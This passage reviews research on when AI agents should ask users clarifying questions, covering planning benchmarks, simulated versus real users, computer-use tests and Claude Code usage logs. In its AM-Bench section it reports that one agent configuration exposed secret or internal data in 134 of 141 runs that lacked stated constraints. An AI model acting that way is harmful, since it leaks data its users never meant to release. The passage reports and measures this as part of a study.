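How much a question burdens the user is harder to measure and can depend on their other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises agents on several tasks at once. If one agent searches for a missing fact instead of asking, the person has more attention left for the other agents.

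### Facts that change the plan

Researchers can calculate what a user's answer is worth in planning problems, because a program called a solver can often find the best plan exactly. Tang and colleagues used this in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing, which they released in November 2026. An agent gets incomplete records and a short request from an operator, who knows several facts missing from the records, such as that a truck broke down this morning. The agent can question the operator, run a solver and submit a plan. A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if it cannot be carried out.

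To value a hidden fact, the solver finds the plan that is safest for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact is true:

Δ = min over plans x of max [ℓ(x; fact true), ℓ(x; fact false)],

where ℓ is the loss. This is minimax regret again. Δ is 0 if a single plan is best in both cases.

Learning a fact can have a value of 0 even when the fact sounds important. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. The price of maltose, another ingredient, does change the best blend.

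The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles, and the records omit a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. This rule is worth 0 to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 to one that also knows all the other hidden facts. A myopic agent could therefore miss the rule, as in the example of the two colleagues' train tickets.

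Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that mattered with look-alikes that didn't change the best plan. In one pair, the fact that matters is that Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, and the look-alike is that Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. An agent that understands its own plan should learn more of the facts that matter than of the look-alikes.

Four models attempted all 43 tasks with a simulated operator:

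| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss if given all the facts | Facts that mattered, learned | Look-alikes learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

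When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the loss came from facts they had failed to find out. GLM-5.3 Flash clearly asked too few questions. The other three models asked regularly, but they learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the look-alikes. On the 17 large tasks that the solver could solve exactly, this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes.

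This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the solver uses the true answer to calculate how much each fact matters. Before asking, the agent couldn't know that vehicle 2 was due back at 10:40 rather than at an earlier time that would have changed the plan. Even an ideal agent would sometimes ask about a look-alike, but it would not miss about half of the facts that mattered, as the best model did. An agent with a solver could try several return times for each vehicle and ask only about the vehicles whose return time affects the plan. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions in this way.

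The rules of the test also make asking harder than usual. Operators answer only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. A real dispatcher would probably reply that one of the drivers has to be back by ten. Tang and colleagues included the rule because an agent could otherwise collect every fact at once. The results show that agents are poor at working out which facts they need, but the results probably exaggerate how often an agent would fail with a helpful colleague.

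If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. This reduced the average loss to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 while asking hardly any questions, because a rejection signaled that something was wrong. A test that scores only the final result can make an agent that seldom asks look much better than it is, since outside a test the drivers may already have left under the first plan.

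### Simulated users and real ones

Most tests of asking use a language model in place of the user, so their results depend on whether it behaves like a person. Tang and colleagues checked this by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The same agent, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also worked with an ordinary simulated operator on these tasks:

| | People | Ordinary simulated operator |
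|---|---|---|
| First plans nobody could carry out | 33% | 48% |
| Final plans nobody could carry out | 8% | 6% |
| Facts mentioned per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |

The agent's first plans were better with people than with the simulated operator, perhaps because people mentioned slightly more facts in each reply. But after a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong, while the simulated operator nearly always explained why.

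That difference can reverse a conclusion about whether to ask. In the shared folder, acting first was better than asking only if more than two thirds of dissatisfied users corrected the assistant. If a correction counts only when it states what the user wanted, the simulated operator's correction rate exceeds that threshold but people's does not, so a developer who relied on the simulation would build an assistant that acts when it should ask.

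The participants were not real dispatchers or nurses. They read the hidden facts from notes, could see whether each plan would work, and could use a helper that pointed out which note a question was about. Real experts might explain more, because they understand why a plan fails, or less, because they are busy.

Tang and colleagues used the recorded sessions to build a second simulated operator, calibrated to imitate people's habits. This operator left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to a wrong plan, and about 1% of its answers were wrong or invented. The results for the four models come from this version. In a check with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 24 smaller tasks, 14 first plans were impossible to carry out with the ordinary simulated operator and 16 with the calibrated one. When the operator gave all the facts at the start, only one or two plans were impossible. The main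 finding therefore does not depend on one particular simulation.

### Questions about what the user has already said

A solver is harder to use for tasks on ordinary websites, but researchers can still record what each question was about. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 tasks, such as comparing products or sending a job offer. A language model played 44 users who varied in age, education, income and time pressure. It rewrote each task in the user's words, often leaving something out, and answered up to five questions per run. On average, the nine models completed 69% of the requirements when they saw the original instruction and 44% when they saw a user's version.

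Of the 609 questions the models asked in the experiment, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. These figures are approximate because they depend on a language model's judgment of whether users had raised a requirement. Two human annotators agreed with that model 85% and 88% of the time, but some agreement would have occurred by chance because the model judged that users had raised most of the requirements.

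How often the models asked also varied a great deal. These are five of the nine:

| Model | Runs with a question, information tasks | Runs with a question, action tasks | Questions about something left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 54% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 49% | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 5% | 40% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 31% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1% | 3% | 33% |

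The models asked questions most often on action tasks, such as booking a stay or sending an email. They rarely asked on information tasks, even though users left out far more there. The models seem to ask too little on information tasks and too much on action tasks.

For action tasks, that conclusion is too harsh. On these tasks, when users had asked to review the work before the agent finished it, the models asked a question in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm something. When users told the agent to go ahead, the models asked in only 16%. A question like "Shall I send this offer for $1,800?" repeats what the user said, but it may prevent an expensive mistake. Li and colleagues also found that in 11% of the cases where a model did worse with a user's version than with the original, the model had stopped because the user asked it to. The automatic check counted these cases as failures because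 the agent hadn't sent or booked anything.

Asking more questions would not have fixed most of the other failures either. In 60% of the cases where a model did worse, it had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. The user had mentioned none of the missed requirements in only 17% of those cases.

Li and colleagues tested this directly by making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. On the users' versions of the tasks, completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, completion fell from 58% to 47%. Five of those 36 tasks changed from success to failure, and one changed from failure to success.

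The simulated users' answers caused part of the problem. In the five failures, they added a constraint that was not in the instruction, such as a year for which the website had no data. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers added details absent from the task, and 9% contradicted it. When a real user adds a detail, they usually do want it, so the experiment doesn't show that questions are useless to real people. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which 451 people replaced simulated users in another test. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

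Forcing an agent to ask questions can help when the answers are reliable and the request has many gaps. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studies agents that turn a request into a database query, and finds that they ask too little by default, often submitting the query while parts of the request are still ambiguous. Making them ask more recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, but each extra question helped less. With two questions, most concerned a real ambiguity. With ten, an average of 4.8 did, while 2.9 concerned things that didn't matter and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer.

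*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports a similar limit for airline and retail customer service. The success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate number, then levelled off or fell as the agent asked more. One proposed explanation is that redundant exchanges clutter the text the agent works from. CLARITI's developers gave the same reason for the harm done by unanswerable questions. None of these figures accounts for how much needless questions annoy people, which would make the best number of questions lower.

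### When the agent doesn't notice what is missing

Agents ask far more readily about a gap that stops their work than about one that doesn't. For AM-Bench, the test with incomplete computer tasks, Huang and colleagues also recorded when agents asked for what was missing. They ran each of the five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the team estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

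| Missing from the request | Runs with a question | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 4.9% | 0% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, the agents finished the task without breaking any of its constraints 76.5% of the time.

The gain in the last column is roughly the share of runs in which the agent asked a question, multiplied by how much an answer added in those runs. An answer added about 75 percentage points when a goal was missing and about 65 when a constraint was missing. Questions about constraints were therefore nearly as valuable as questions about goals, but agents asked them less than a sixth as often.

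An agent that hasn't been given a goal has an obvious reason to ask, because it has nothing to produce, but an agent that hasn't been given the constraints can carry on without asking. In 141 runs with missing constraints, one combination of model and harness exposed secret or internal data 134 times, and it completed the task in 119 of those. In the shared folder, an assistant is likely to notice that it doesn't know whether the user wants files archived or deleted, but it probably won't notice that it is missing a rule against moving the legal department's files.

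AM-Bench may exaggerate the failure because it scores agents against rules that nobody told them. An assistant cannot ask about every rule that might exist. It can reasonably ask before it opens a file of passwords, but the user is responsible for mentioning a rule that has no visible sign. The estimates also assume that one question would supply all the missing information, so the true gains from asking would probably be smaller.

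The average rate at which agents asked questions varied more across the four harnesses (the software surrounding the model) than across the five models. Agents running in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Developers who want an assistant to ask more may therefore have more effect by changing the harness than by changing the model, though most of the variation came from NullClaw.

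*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a mobile phone, also found that the agents frequently failed to recognise that they needed to ask a question. The questions they did ask were nearly always specific and answerable.

Research assistants show the same weakness in their reports. Wen and colleagues took complete research questions from three existing tests and removed details such as the period, the population or the technical terms. They then sorted each agent's response by whether it asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. With nearly all the important details gone, the results varied between the three tests within these ranges:

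| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |

The reports covered between 26% and 65% less of what the complete question required. When the team removed the words "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about a drug treatment for bleeding, the report was mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader would have had little warning that the report answered a different question.

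Stating an assumption didn't solve the problem. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent noticed no gap. That doesn't mean stating assumptions does harm, since agents probably notice the worst gaps most easily. But a stated assumption helps only if the user reads it and asks for another report.

Whether these agents asked too little depends on what the user wanted. A question about the drug that doesn't mention tonsils makes sense, and some people who ask it want a broad answer. But when a report takes many searches to write and a long time to read, asking a ten-second question first can easily be worthwhile. An agent that asks in 1% of such cases is almost certainly asking too little.

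### What usage logs show

The tests use tasks that researchers made or adapted, but companies can also study how their assistants handle real users' work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. User interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly, and on complex tasks Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted.

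New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Experienced users let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong.

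Anthropic had Claude classify why each side stopped the work. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
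| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague request. When Claude Code needs a password, it is right to ask because it cannot guess. Stops that offer a choice of approaches are the most likely to be unnecessary, because some users would want Claude to pick one and continue, though others would have a strong preference.

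Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude may ask too little. In almost a third of interruptions, the user corrected Claude or supplied something it lacked. Claude probably should have asked a question in some of these cases, but the log doesn't show whether it had any sign that something was missing. The log also omits mistakes that the user didn't notice, so a long stretch of work without a question or an interruption could mean either that Claude understood the request or that nobody was watching.

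Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. The data come from programmers using a single company's product between late 2025 and early 2026. To measure the value of a question, Anthropic would have to compare similar sessions in which Claude did and did not ask it, ideally deciding at random whether Claude asks. Logs of ordinary use can't provide that comparison because Claude asks more questions on harder tasks.

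The study does suggest that an assistant can often act and be corrected afterwards instead of asking first. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is far below the proportion of tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled irreversible, partly because the definitions differ and partly because agents use such tools less often than others. But when agents take a large number of actions, even a small proportion means many that nobody can undo.

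### What developers tell their assistants to do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, instructs the assistant to think about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). This is close to the value-of-information rule, but it doesn't quantify the burden of asking a question. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should often fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

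In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally favors good judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. In its usage study, the company says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same.

Some of the measured behaviour fits these documents. In PersonaCUABench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked more than the other models, and both asked much more often before taking actions than when gathering information. One would expect this from an assistant that fills in harmless details itself and takes more care over side effects.

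Other results fit less well. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly distinguished the facts that would change its plan from those that wouldn't, a distinction the Model Spec calls for. In AM-Bench, all 20 combinations of model and harness, eight of them with an OpenAI model, failed every task whose constraints were missing. When Wen and colleagues removed nearly every important detail from research questions, their version of GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on fewer than one in five.

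Researchers often ran these models in their own software with their own instructions, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's products may behave differently. Almost any number of questions could satisfy a rule to ask "as appropriate", so it is hard to prove that an assistant has broken it. A stricter rule would require the assistant to say, before each question, which action the answer could change. A user could then see that a question about the price of glucose syrup had no bearing on the blend.
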